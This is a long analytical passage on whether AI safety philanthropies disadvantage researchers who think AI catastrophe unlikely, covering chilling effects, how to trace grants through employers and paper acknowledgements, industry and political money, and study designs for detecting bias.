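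*Democratising Risk*, by Cremer and Kemp, went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers. They report that some people tried to prevent its publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These people, often senior scholars, said privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cost them money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Others thanked Cremer and Kemp for publishing the paper but said they would not have dared to write it themselves. Cremer and Kemp mention no threat from a funder. The fear seems to have passed from senior researchers to junior ones.

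The size of the grants made the fear plausible. *Democratising Risk* calculated from Open Philanthropy's online database that the funder had given $196 million by 1 December 2021 for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. More than $14 million had gone to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

The funders replied in the discussion of the post. Will MacAskill wrote that he was excited to fund critical work on the movement's ideas and asked people who wanted to do it to email him. Another grantmaker said such criticism would not be "a black mark" in any funding decision he made. A third person wrote that whoever had said funders would be upset "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds said it was interested in paying for critiques. These replies are good evidence of what the four intended, but they came after publication and would reassure only later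 critics who read and believed them.

One commenter in the discussion argued that researchers who consistently make bad arguments should eventually lose funding, but admitted that people inside a field find it hard to tell a bad criticism from a criticism of the prevailing view. An optimist faces this problem with a grantmaker who thinks the case for danger is strong.

The critic who argued with Muehlhauser agreed that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with people who were highly critical of it, but guessed that this was "much less true" of Good Ventures. The critic thought that public criticism of Good Ventures or Moskovitz could well affect whether a recommended grant went through, and that people needed to know this when deciding how open to be about their opinions. Muehlhauser's reply dealt with other parts of the comment. The critic gave no example, so this is one informed person's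 guess. It also concerns criticism of a donor, which an optimist could avoid while still arguing that AI is safe.

Oliver Habryka has made a related complaint. In the podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he argued that Moskovitz's concern for his reputation had stifled Open Philanthropy since about mid-2023 or early 2024. Moskovitz has explained that he did not give reasons for particular decisions because people used any extra information to attack him, and that he would "choose to be less legible instead". This is understandable from a donor who gets a lot of criticism. But when people don't know what a funder will reject, the cautious ones will avoid proposing anything that might come close, and they can't learn from vague refusals that they are being too cautious.

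Fear also leads people to withhold the details others would need to check whether it is justified. In an online discussion, one person accused Open Philanthropy of making a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund pointless, but would not name the project in case this harmed its chances of getting money from Open Philanthropy. The person later admitted partly misunderstanding what happened. Other critics of the movement have argued that there are few examples of suppressed criticism because the suppression works. That may be true, but there would also be few examples if little criticism were suppressed, so the shortage is not evidence for either side.

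In one public case, involving the Survival and Flourishing Fund, John Wentworth's statements clearly cost him money. The company that runs the fund's rounds also says it does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public discussion of AI, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Optimists who write polemics might take that as a warning, although it applies equally to pessimists who write them.

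These cases involve a critic of the field's methods, critics of a donor, and a researcher whose statements a fund found objectionable. None involves an AI optimist who decided not to apply to a safety funder for fear of being refused, and no well-known optimist seems to have described doing so. The cases make it likely that some optimists have had this fear, but they don't show how many.

A funder can be at fault for deterring applicants even if all its decisions are fair. Suppose 100 optimists plan to apply to a fund, and then one of its senior staff tells a conference that people who dismiss AI doom are not serious researchers. Half of the optimists give up. The fund assesses the other 50 fairly and accepts 20% of them, the same rate as for everyone else. An auditor who read every application, score and letter would find no bias, but optimists would probably have received ten more grants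 without the remark. A fund is less to blame for a false rumour it did nothing to start, though it is more responsible if it knows about the rumour and could easily correct it.

If fear of bias means that only optimists with the strongest proposals apply, the 100 optimists in the opening example might succeed 30% of the time, compared with 20% for other applicants. A defender could then cite the success rates as proof that the funder favours optimists. Fear can also remove optimists from the figures, because an analyst would code those who keep quiet about their views as "unknown" and leave them out of the 400.

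### Changing who decides

Some funders have tried to attract people with other views by giving different people a say in grant decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund split its 2026 main round into Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks, with twelve part-time recommenders across the three. It had expected the Freedom track to recommend $2 million to $4 million, but by mid-October that track's total was $31.22 million, about half of the whole round. The Main track's total was $13.49 million and the Fairness track's was $8.02 million.

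The tracks are named after political values, not views on how likely a catastrophe is. A Freedom track might well suit Pope, who has said he worries about AI being used for censorship. But a large total shows only that recommenders found projects they liked. The fund has not published how many optimists applied to any track.

Lightcone Commons, the new joint funding platform, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. It had confirmed fifteen evaluators by 1 November 2026, including Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, another prominent pessimist. Yudkowsky's test of a funder's openness was whether people with the dissenting view could direct money, and pessimists now have some power to do so on the Commons. None of the fifteen is well known as an AI optimist, and optimists can see all the names on the site when deciding whether to apply.

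## Tracing money that reaches optimists through their employers

In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,642,273 for Nora Belrose's research, but the recipient column names her employer, EleutherAI, not her. A list of recipients shows who got the first payment but leaves out most of the staff, contractors, fellows and smaller grantees whom the recipient then pays.

Open Philanthropy's grant entries vary in how clearly they identify the people the money supports. Neel Nanda received $70,000 under his own name for independent research on interpretability. *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* records $116,072 to a university, and only the summary shows that the money was for a postdoctoral job for Sam Marks. *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group Interpretability Work* names Atticus Geiger as the leader of a $737,000 project, but not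 the people his mentorship programme would train. *Apollo Research General Support* records $2,178,700 for an organisation that tests AI models, and names nobody. Most new entries have no summary, so a grant like the one for Marks would now appear only as a grant to a university.

Sometimes the money passes through several organisations. According to the imprint of a 2023 issue of the magazine Asterisk, the magazine had a grant from Open Philanthropy, and the charity Effective Ventures was its fiscal sponsor. Two of Manifund's regrantors later gave $70,000 to an Asterisk fellowship for people who blog about AI, and Manifund's list does not name the fellows. An optimist could have written for the magazine or held a fellowship without appearing in any funder's records.

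### A tracing procedure

The analyst can follow the money in four steps:

1. Read the grant entry and any summary, and record the date, the purpose and everyone it names.
2. Find out who worked for the recipient on that date, from an archived copy of its staff page or its tax return for the year.
3. Search those people's papers for acknowledgements of funding, which may also reveal fellows and co-authors who were never on the staff.
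4. Look up what each person had published about AI risk before the award, using the same categories and cutoffs as for direct grantees.

The date matters in the second step because staff lists change quickly. EleutherAI now lists three people on its interpretability team: Belrose, David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. Alex Mallen, who wrote two papers with Belrose, appears as a researcher in EleutherAI's 2024 tax return but is no longer on the staff page.

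Tax records name only some of the people a nonprofit pays. According to Siviq, a website that republishes US nonprofits' filings, EleutherAI had 15 employees in 2024, but its return names only six because the form asks for officers and the best-paid staff. EleutherAI also gave $277,822 to individuals the return does not name. The public copy omits donors' names too.

For each person, the analyst should record how directly the evidence connects them to the money. If the grant names someone, the funder almost certainly considered that person. If they were only on the staff at the time, the funder may never have heard of them, and it cannot have judged the opinions of someone who joined two years later. Only grants that name the person provide much evidence about bias in the funder's decisions.

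It is often quicker to start with the optimists than with the grants. An analyst with a list of 120 optimists can look up where each of them worked in each year, then search for grants to those employers. This method is better for finding out whether a funder has ever paid optimists. Calculating the optimists' share of all the people a funder supports also requires going through everyone else it supports.

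### The EleutherAI grant

According to Open Philanthropy's summary, the $2,642,273 was for Belrose to do interpretability research over four years and hire other researchers to assist her. In an online discussion, Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, described the grant as $2.6 million over three years. She may have misremembered, or the terms may have changed. The grant averages about $661,000 a year over four years, or $881,000 over three. If the three-year version is right, it runs out around November 2026, a year earlier than the summary implies.

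Biderman described the process as pleasant and very easy. She and Belrose spent about half an hour explaining their research and another half hour discussing what they wanted to do next. She recalled that some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised that the two organisations had common interests. As a grateful grantee she is not a neutral source, but she described a conversation about technical papers and mentioned no discussion of how likely a catastrophe was.

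"AI is easy to control", the essay with the 1% estimate, probably came out too late to show whether Open Philanthropy knew it was paying an optimist. It was published at about the same time as the award, and was public by 1 December 2023, when Byrnes published his reply. The grant entry gives only the month of the award, but staff would have decided earlier.

An earlier essay is better evidence. Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, published on 16 September 2023, argues against a government moratorium on AI research. The section "Alignment optimism" sets out the white-box argument, which she believed nobody had put in writing before. She also thought that nearly all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps in ability, and that such jumps were unlikely by default.

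The September essay gives no probability of catastrophe and calls sudden jumps "very scary", so a strict coder could choose "mixed". "Optimist" seems the better code, because the white-box argument and her doubts about sudden jumps together imply that a catastrophe is unlikely unless governments make a mistake. The essay appeared on the effective altruism movement's main forum about two months before the award. Anyone at Open Philanthropy who looked her up that autumn could easily have found it, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.

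Belrose still runs the interpretability team, and ML Anthology lists five papers by her from 2025 and 2026, all technical. That suggests the work the grant was meant to support went ahead, but it doesn't show who paid for it. EleutherAI's tax return doesn't name its donors. If Good Ventures was the donor, its own returns should show its payments to EleutherAI in each year, since they name recipients. Without those returns, an outsider can't tell whether the grant has been paid in full.

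### Three ways to count it

Suppose a table has 100 grants worth $100 million in total, including this one, and no other recipient is an optimist. The result then depends on how the analyst codes EleutherAI:

| Coding | Optimists' share of grants | Optimists' share of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral organisation | 0% | 0% |
| Grant to one optimist, all the money credited to her | 1% | 2.6% |
| Grant to one optimist, only her pay credited to her | 1% | About 0.7% |

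The first row is easy to defend if the unit of analysis is the organisation. EleutherAI's stated mission, to advance research on interpretability and alignment and to teach people about the capabilities, limitations and risks of AI, is neither optimistic nor pessimistic. But the row omits that Open Philanthropy made the grant for Belrose's work.

The last row counts four years of her 2024 pay, which was $164,709 including benefits, for a total of about $659,000. This assumes that the grant covers her whole salary and that her pay stays the same. The other three-quarters of the grant pays for colleagues and other costs. The table should not count her colleagues as optimists just because she hired them.

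For a test of how funders treat people, the best coding is "one grant to one optimist." The full dollar amount is also useful because Belrose directs the research it pays for, but it should appear with a note that most of the money goes to others. The analyst has to code everyone in the table the same way. Crediting Belrose with her whole team's budget but a pessimist with only a salary would make the funder look generous to optimists.

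Open Philanthropy's contest paid Pope $50,000. A search limited to direct payments to him and Belrose would find that sum but miss the EleutherAI grant, which is about 53 times as large.

### Acknowledgements in academic papers

Many academics get safety money through a university or a fellowship, and the acknowledgements in their papers may be the only public record that connects them to it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), for example, lists Coefficient Giving as a funder of four authors, identified only by their initials. It also lists the Israel Science Foundation, the European Union, Hyundai and the US defence research agency DARPA as funders, but gives no amounts for any of them.

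A search has to allow for several names for the same funder. *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models* (2024) says that Good Ventures funded one author, Artem Karpov, through an Open Philanthropy programme for people early in their careers. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), one author thanks the "OpenPhilanthropy AI Fellowship". A search for only "Coefficient Giving" would miss both papers, and a search for "Open Philanthropy" with a space would miss the second.

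Sometimes the named funder is itself a grantee or an intermediary. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) credits the Alignment Research Center with funding the project, a mentorship programme in Cambridge with paying for computing and research meetings, and two research centres with hosting some of the authors. Tracing the original donors would mean repeating the procedure for each organisation, and the hosts' desk space has no dollar figure.

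Papers that acknowledge funding also come out months or years after the award, and a fellowship may support a student through several unrelated papers. The analyst should use the award date if it can be found, and otherwise treat the publication date as the latest possible award date.

These acknowledgements don't show that a safety funder paid an academic sceptic, because they don't include the author's views on catastrophe. The best way to find such a case is to start with academics who have publicly argued against the case for doom and read the acknowledgements in their papers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who describe AI as a "normal technology", would be sensible first choices.

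Even a traceable academic can be hard to classify. Sam Marks's grant is dated September 2023. He later posted a long comment under Byrnes's critique, explaining where he agreed and disagreed with Belrose and Pope, but it came at least two months after the award and so cannot be used to classify his views at the time.

Affiliations can also be misleading. EleutherAI organises research with volunteers and lets them put its name on their papers. Biderman said that three of the five people who wrote one well-known interpretability paper had done so. An EleutherAI affiliation therefore does not prove that someone received a salary from EleutherAI, and Pope's 2024 paper with Belrose does not show that he received any of her grant.

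### General support and Epoch AI

An organisation that receives a general support grant decides whom to pay, so no part of the grant can be attributed to a particular employee. Suppose a lab with 20 staff, one of them an optimist, receives $2,178,700, the amount of Apollo's grant. An analyst could credit the optimist with nothing, an equal share of $108,935, or the whole sum on the grounds that it kept the lab open. The equal share has no better basis than the other two, though it looks precise.

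It is safer to leave general support out of the main count of optimists and report it separately, with a list of the optimists on staff when the grant was made. The list can show that a funder did not insist on agreement from everyone at the organisations it backed, but it can't show that the funder chose the optimists. The analyst also shouldn't assign the organisation a single view. Asterisk's imprint attributes the magazine's views to its editorial staff, "especially where they contradict each other", and many research groups could say the same.

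In 2025 three Epoch AI staff members, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, left to found Mechanize, an investor-backed company that aims to automate all work. Coefficient Giving had funded Epoch for years, so some of its money presumably helped pay people whom many in the safety community would call accelerationists.

But their later company is poor evidence of the views they held at Epoch. Barnett had already written in September 2023 about the dangers of an indefinite pause in AI development, and Belrose recommended his essay in her own. Someone can oppose a pause without thinking a catastrophe unlikely or wanting development to speed up. A coder would need dated statements from each of the three before calling any of them an optimist or an accelerationist.

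Coefficient Giving's $68 million renewal of Epoch's funding came after Mechanize's three founders had left, so none of that money should be counted as funding for them. The renewal suggests that the founding of Mechanize did not deter the funder from supporting Epoch, but it doesn't show how the funder would respond to an application from the founders.

### Paying the person and paying for the argument

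A defender of Open Philanthropy could fairly cite the EleutherAI grant to show that optimism did not disqualify a researcher. A critic could reply that interpretability is useful whether or not Belrose is right about the risk, and that the real test is whether a safety funder would pay her to argue that the risk is small.

The strongest evidence against the critic comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting ordinary events, estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade each other. The superforecasters generally thought an AI catastrophe was much less likely than the specialists did. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Open Philanthropy called the results "the best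 recent challenge to our AI worldview" and gave the institute a separate $75,000 prize.

Open Philanthropy also recommended two grants to the institute, worth $6.3 million over three years. Adding the prize brings the total to almost $6.4 million, but only the prize, about 1% of that, rewarded a challenge to Open Philanthropy's own views. The tournament ended in October 2022 and the grants followed in December. Open Philanthropy says that they were for future research and that it gave no money specifically for the tournament.

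The grants still matter because they paid in advance for research by a group whose methods could easily produce low estimates of the risk, and perhaps already had. But the institute collects other people's forecasts and is not itself an optimist. A later study could just as well have found that the risk was higher than Open Philanthropy thought.

| Open Philanthropy award | To an optimist? | For work on the size of the risk? | Paid in advance? |
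|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, $2,642,273 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, $6.3 million | No single view | Probably in part | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute, $75,000 | No single view | Yes | No |
| Pope's essay prize, $50,000 | Depends on the cutoff | Yes | No |

No row has "yes" in all three columns. There seems to be no public record of a safety funder paying a known optimist in advance to make the case that catastrophe is unlikely. This pattern would appear if a funder was biased against the argument but not the person, had never received such a proposal, or refused every proposal to argue for a fixed conclusion.

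One way to separate these explanations is to check whether the same funder pays for warnings about AI. Between April 2025 and June 2026, Manifund's regrantors gave $100,000 to a feature film meant as a cautionary tale about humanity gradually losing power to AI, $10,000 to a documentary on AI risks, and $2,000 to videos about the threat of extinction. None of the 146 grants in that period has a title suggesting that the project argues the opposite case. The closest is probably a $20,000 grant for a YouTube channel about progress studies, a movement that studies how to speed up human progress.

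So Manifund's regrantors as a group do fund advocacy, which weakens the innocent explanation that they avoid it altogether. Other innocent explanations remain. Perhaps no optimist asked them for money, and a regrantor who wants to reduce AI risk may honestly think that a film about it helps and a film dismissing it does not. Titles are also a crude guide to what a project argues. The comparison is worth repeating for other funders, as long as the analyst defines advocacy in writing before looking at the lists.

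Refusals need the same care. EleutherAI once applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and was turned down. According to one of the fund's managers, this was because most of its work seemed likely to make AI more capable, and the fund said it would be interested in paying some of the same people to work on alignment. The applicant was a co-founder who later became known for warning about extinction. If an analyst coded EleutherAI as an optimist organisation because Belrose works there now, the refusal would look like a safety funder rejecting optimists. The manager also said that Open Philanthropy had never considered a grant to EleutherAI, though people around the group later heard that it had refused one.

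### Salaries at AI companies

No grant database records what an AI company pays its researchers. Companies don't file the kind of return that reveals Belrose's salary, and papers by their staff usually give affiliations but not pay. Neel Nanda's $70,000 grant is public, and so is the $200,000 he gave as a Manifund regrantor to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligence. His salary at Google DeepMind, where he now works, is not public.

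The analyst should record the employer and the dates, and mark the amount as missing rather than zero. For example, if three of ten optimists have had safety grants, five work at AI companies and two have neither, then seven have had no safety grant, but five of those seven have had support for their work through their employers.

Company jobs also reduce the number of people who might apply for a grant. In the earlier example, 400 of the 4,200 eligible researchers were optimists, or 9.5%. Suppose 150 of the optimists and 800 of the others had company jobs they did not want to leave. Of the remaining 3,250 people, 250 would be optimists, or 7.7%. Some of the apparent gap between optimists' share of the field and their share of grants would then come from where they work, and an analyst with only grant records could not detect this.

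## Counting money from industry, investors and other donors

Industry also pays for work on AI. A defender of safety funders could argue that optimists are therefore at no real disadvantage, because industry has far more to spend and good reason to favor people who think AI is safe. Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That is about 44 times the $1.85 billion that the *AI safety funder bulletin* expects the funders it lists to give in 2026.

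But researchers cannot apply for most of the money Anthropic spends. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic is not an AI optimist either. Shultz (2026) points out in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* that the company's listing documents warn that AI might cause the end of the world. To test the defender's argument, an analyst has to sort outside money by what it pays for.

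### Companies and campaigns

Extropic, a chip designer founded by the avowed accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, raised $14.1 million in 2023 in a round led by the investment firm Kindred Ventures. When Mechanize launched in April 2025, it named backers including Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. The investors in both companies bought shares in businesses that might make money. A defender could cite these investments as proof that rich people will back those whom safety funders dislike, but they don't show that anyone in venture capital would pay an optimist to find out whether AI is dangerous.

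Venture capital is also hard to trace. American companies that raise money privately usually file a Form D with the financial regulator, which lists the amount raised but not the investors. Investors' names generally come from the company's own announcement, and outsiders rarely learn how much each one invested.

Political money is better documented. Leading the Future is a network of political committees that favors light regulation and national AI rules that would override state laws. Its main committee is a *super PAC*, which can raise unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates but cannot give the money to them. In its filing with the Federal Election Commission, Leading the Future (2026) reported $50.1 million in contributions by the end of 2025. According to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, the total had reached $75.5 million by 31 March 2026, all but about half a million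 of it from four people. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million. Citation Needed, a project by the writer Molly White that tracks this spending, counts $80.8 million for the network's super PACs. The difference may include pledges, or money that went to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. The $80.8 million is the safer figure to quote, with the $140 million given as the network's own claim.

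This money buys election advertising, and industry donors are on both sides. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a $1 million donor to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that none of it went to elections. A single total for "industry political money" would therefore combine gifts to opposing causes. Optimists who dislike regulation might welcome Leading the Future's advertising, but it does not fund their research.

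### Independent work

The outside funding most like a safety grant comes in much smaller amounts. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz began giving grants to open-source AI developers, mainly people who build and maintain software, and took no shares in return. Emergent Ventures, which the economist Tyler Cowen runs at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, funds individuals with ambitious ideas in almost any field. Cowen has argued against pausing AI development, so optimists have little reason to fear his reaction to their opinions. The Cosmos Institute makes small grants for work on AI and human autonomy.

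These are probably the best places for an optimist to look for money that doesn't depend on reducing catastrophic risk, though none of them specialises in alignment research. They announce winners but not rejected applicants, so nobody can tell from their lists whether optimists do better there than at a safety funder.

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technologies such as nanotechnology, gives AI risk more weight in its grant criteria than its reputation suggests. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* call, which closed on 31 October 2026, offered typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. The criteria included how far a project would reduce existential risk from AI and whether it could make meaningful progress within short timelines for AGI. Optimists might struggle to score well on existential risk, and capability sceptics would have to plan around an AGI date they don't believe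 in. The institute also strongly preferred people who would work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. However, its stated worry in the call is that a few organisations will control computing, talent and decisions, which is close to Pope's worry about AI in the hands of a few people.

The British government's Alignment Project is larger. Business Today reports that the fund has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI, or about a fifth, and that each project typically receives between £50,000 and £1 million. OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice of projects and it wants independent teams to test "diverse assumptions". The fund covers subjects from economics and game theory to cryptography. Nothing in Business Today's account suggests that the fund asks applicants how likely they think a catastrophe is. Applicants do have to propose alignment work,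 but researchers can do that whatever they think the odds are.

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for further training of existing AI models. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the company asks for safety research on *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and modify, and says its list of topics is deliberately incomplete. One listed question is whether narrow harmful training makes a model misbehave more broadly only when the data is intentionally bad, or whether ordinary further training could do this by accident. An optimist who expects a reassuring answer would fit the call well, but the credits pay only for computing, so she would still need a salary from elsewhere.

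### Harm and fairness

Suppose a safety funder refuses an optimist's proposal because of her opinions, and a month later the British government pays for the same project. The government's grant reduces the harm to her, but the refusal was still biased.

To see how much harm remains, suppose a fair funder would accept 20% of optimists' proposals and a biased one accepts 10%. An optimist can also apply to one other funder that pays for the same kind of work, and the two funders decide independently. Her chance of winning at least one grant is

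1 − (chance the safety funder refuses) × (chance the other funder refuses)

| Other funder's acceptance rate | Her chance if the safety funder is fair | Her chance if it is biased | Loss from bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other funder | 20% | 10% | 10 points |
| 15% | 32% | 23.5% | 8.5 points |
| 80% | 84% | 82% | 2 points |

The safety funder is equally biased in every row. The loss from that bias is the gap between the fair and biased acceptance rates, multiplied by the chance that the second funder rejects the proposal. A second funder that accepts 15% of proposals therefore reduces the loss by only 15%. Spending on chips and election adverts belongs in the top row, even if it totals billions, because an optimist with a research proposal cannot apply for that money.

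It favors the defender to assume that funders decide independently. Grantmakers talk to each other and use the same advisers, and a proposal that one finds unconvincing will often fail with the next. Foresight may pass an application on to Lightcone Commons if the applicant agrees. If two funders share a prejudice against optimists, an optimist's chance with the second is lower than its overall acceptance rate suggests.

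### One researcher with four options

The example is again the researcher who wanted $150,000 to plant a hidden goal in a small language model and see whether ordinary training removed it. She wants to choose the experiment herself and publish whatever she finds. In the table, the safety grant's topics come from Open Philanthropy (2025), and the government grant is based on the Alignment Project. The company and venture capital columns describe typical arrangements, which vary a lot.

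| | Safety grant | Company job | Venture capital | Government grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $50,000 to $5 million in the 2025 call | A salary, often well above $150,000 a year, plus computing | Often millions, in exchange for part of her company | £50,000 to £1 million |
| Freedom to publish | Usually hers | The company decides | Hers at first, but investors may want to keep valuable results private | Usually hers, subject to the grant's terms |
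| Choice of topic | Hers within 21 areas, and this one was a favourite | Mostly the company's | Whatever could become a product | Hers within alignment |

The company job probably pays best, but it gives her the least of what she wants. Her employer could cancel the experiment if its priorities changed, or decline to publish the result. Even if it published the paper unaltered, readers would have reason to be suspicious, because a company that sells AI would benefit from a finding that ordinary training removes hidden goals. The same finding would be more persuasive from an independent researcher, so for her the job is a poor substitute for independent work, even if the experiment is identical.

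Venture capital is an even worse fit for her. Anyone could use her result for free once she published it, so she would have nothing to sell. She could start a company that tests models for hidden goals, but she would spend much of her time on customers, and a reassuring result might reduce demand for her tests.

The government grant is the closest match because it could cover the whole $150,000 and the experiment is alignment research by any reasonable definition. But it is only one fund, she can apply only when a call is open, and a good proposal can still lose to better ones. Tinker credits would also help. If her budget is $30,000 for computing and $120,000 for living costs, the credits could cover the computing, but she would still need to find the other 80%.

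Industry money therefore does little to reduce the harm of a biased refusal for this researcher. Another optimist might be content to study the inside of neural networks wherever the equipment is best. A company job could easily be better for him than any grant he was likely to win, so a biased refusal would do him almost no harm. The defender's argument holds for only some optimists, and an analyst can't tell which ones without knowing what each wanted to do.

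Company money is more relevant to the claim that safety funders have biased the whole field. Companies employ many of the people who study AI risk, some very worried and some not, so an analyst who looked only at philanthropic grants could overestimate the funders' influence on which questions researchers ask.

### How outside offers distort the grant records

Company jobs can reduce the number of optimists who apply to safety funders. They can also lower the success rate of those who do apply, because companies are likely to hire the strongest candidates.

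Suppose 100 optimists consider applying to a fair funder. Forty have strong proposals, which succeed 35% of the time, and 60 have ordinary proposals, which succeed 10% of the time. If all of them applied, 14 strong and 6 ordinary proposals would win, a success rate of 20%. Now suppose 20 of the people with strong proposals take company jobs instead. The funder receives 80 applications from optimists and accepts 13, or about 16%. If other applicants have the same mix of proposals and lose nobody to industry, they still succeed 20% of the time. Even someone with access to the funder's private files could mistake the gap for prejudice.

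The gap disappears if other researchers leave for industry at the same rate as optimists, so it matters whether optimists get better outside offers. It seems plausible that they do, since an optimist is less likely to have moral objections to working for a company that builds powerful AI. But AI companies also hire many people who are worried about AI, partly to work on safety. There seems to be no public data comparing the two groups' job offers.

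Outside money can also affect the funder's decisions. Many grantmakers ask whether someone else would pay for a project if they did not, as the Long-Term Future Fund did with mechanistic interpretability. This is sensible when money is short. But a grantmaker might assume that an optimist can always get a job in industry, and never ask whether a pessimist with an identical CV could too. That would be decision bias, even if the grantmaker only meant to avoid wasting money.

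### The money expected from AI fortunes

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects philanthropic money to grow enormously. He gave a figure of "$40-ish billion" a year in an interview, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). This is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Spending 10% of that each year would come to $37 billion.

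Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. OpenAI's listing has slipped to 2027, according to Garfinkle (2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Greg Brockman said on 4 November that he thought the company would probably be ready in 2027 (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

Most of Anthropic's new wealth is not yet available either. Employees could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day, but the company can keep most of the rest locked up for as long as 180 days, until about mid-May 2027. The co-founders may have to wait a year. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares at $112 billion, based on the offer price of $83 a share. At the first trade price of $111.50, it was worth about $150 billion, but the price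 then fell. Any dollar figure for these pledges should include the date and share price.

The 10% spending rate is also optimistic. American private foundations must pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and donor-advised funds have no legal minimum. At 5%, the $370 billion would produce $18.5 billion a year, half of Berger's figure. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy*, the philanthropy adviser Geneva Global expects AI donors to end up nearer the floor than the ceiling, because rich people have generally done so.

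Berger's figure covers every cause, from malaria to animal welfare. Even 5% of the $37 billion would mean $1.85 billion a year for AI safety, enough to double the bulletin's 2026 total.

### Whether new donors will fund a wider range of views

If there were more donors, applicants could have more people to ask, and any one refusal could do less harm. Berger said in July that he saw "a great deal of room" for other organisations and did not expect Coefficient Giving to be overwhelmingly dominant. He has an interest in saying so, but it is plausible, given that Anthropic has about 5,300 employees and matches their gifts of shares. Some of them will surely want to fund things that Coefficient Giving wouldn't.

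Others expect most of the money to go to familiar causes. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) predicts tens of billions of dollars for the movement's causes. Shultz, who dislikes the movement, thinks that many of Anthropic's newly rich staff are effective altruists or sympathetic to them. People who chose to work at a company that openly warns of catastrophe are probably more worried about AI than the average researcher. A few may have narrower priorities than the existing funders. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes one grantmaker's narrow focus on work that might delay or avert unaligned superintelligence, which leaves an optimist very little to propose.

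New donors can also rely on the same advisers. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Cari Tuna said in a conversation published by Stanford PACS (2026) that more than $200 million of the year's funding came from donors other than her and Moskovitz, which is roughly a fifth of the total. But Coefficient Giving's staff still choose what to recommend to those donors, so having more donors does little to help an optimist whom the staff never consider.

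Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *The Flood* that staff at AI companies hold a wide range of views but will find only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington, most of them committed to the same strategy. His main example is a draft federal bill that combined safety rules for advanced AI with limits on state laws. Prominent safety groups attacked it, and no well-funded group with the opposite view argued that the safety gains might justify the limits. Leicht admits that he liked the draft. He wants a greater variety of organisations that take safety seriously, so donors who followed his advice might widen the debate about how to reduce the risk without funding anyone who thinks the risk is small.

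The new money may also depend on the financial success of the industry it is meant to scrutinise. Stan (2026), a journalist, argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent checks on AI companies increasingly rise and fall with those companies' share prices. If so, a fall in share prices could make every safety funder reject more proposals at once, from optimists and pessimists alike, and an analyst comparing two years would have to allow for that.

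Much of the new giving will be hard to study because Anthropic works with companies that run donor-advised funds, such as Daffy. An Anthropic engineer could pay an optimist's salary for years through such a fund, and the public record would show only that the fund paid a charity.

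## Study designs that could detect bias

Some studies that could detect bias would need a funder to share its files, while others would need only volunteers to read proposals. Researchers have used several of these designs to look for bias in science funding, mostly bias by race or sex, and their results give some idea of what each design can establish.

### Applicant records

The most direct method is to compare success rates among all applicants, including those the funder rejected. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) keeps records that allow this. In 2011 Donna Ginther and her colleagues used them to study applications for the R01, NIH's main research grant. According to figures in Kaiser (2011), they analysed 83,188 applications, of which 1,149 came from Black scientists. If those had succeeded as often as white scientists' applications, Black scientists would have won 337 grants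 instead of 185.

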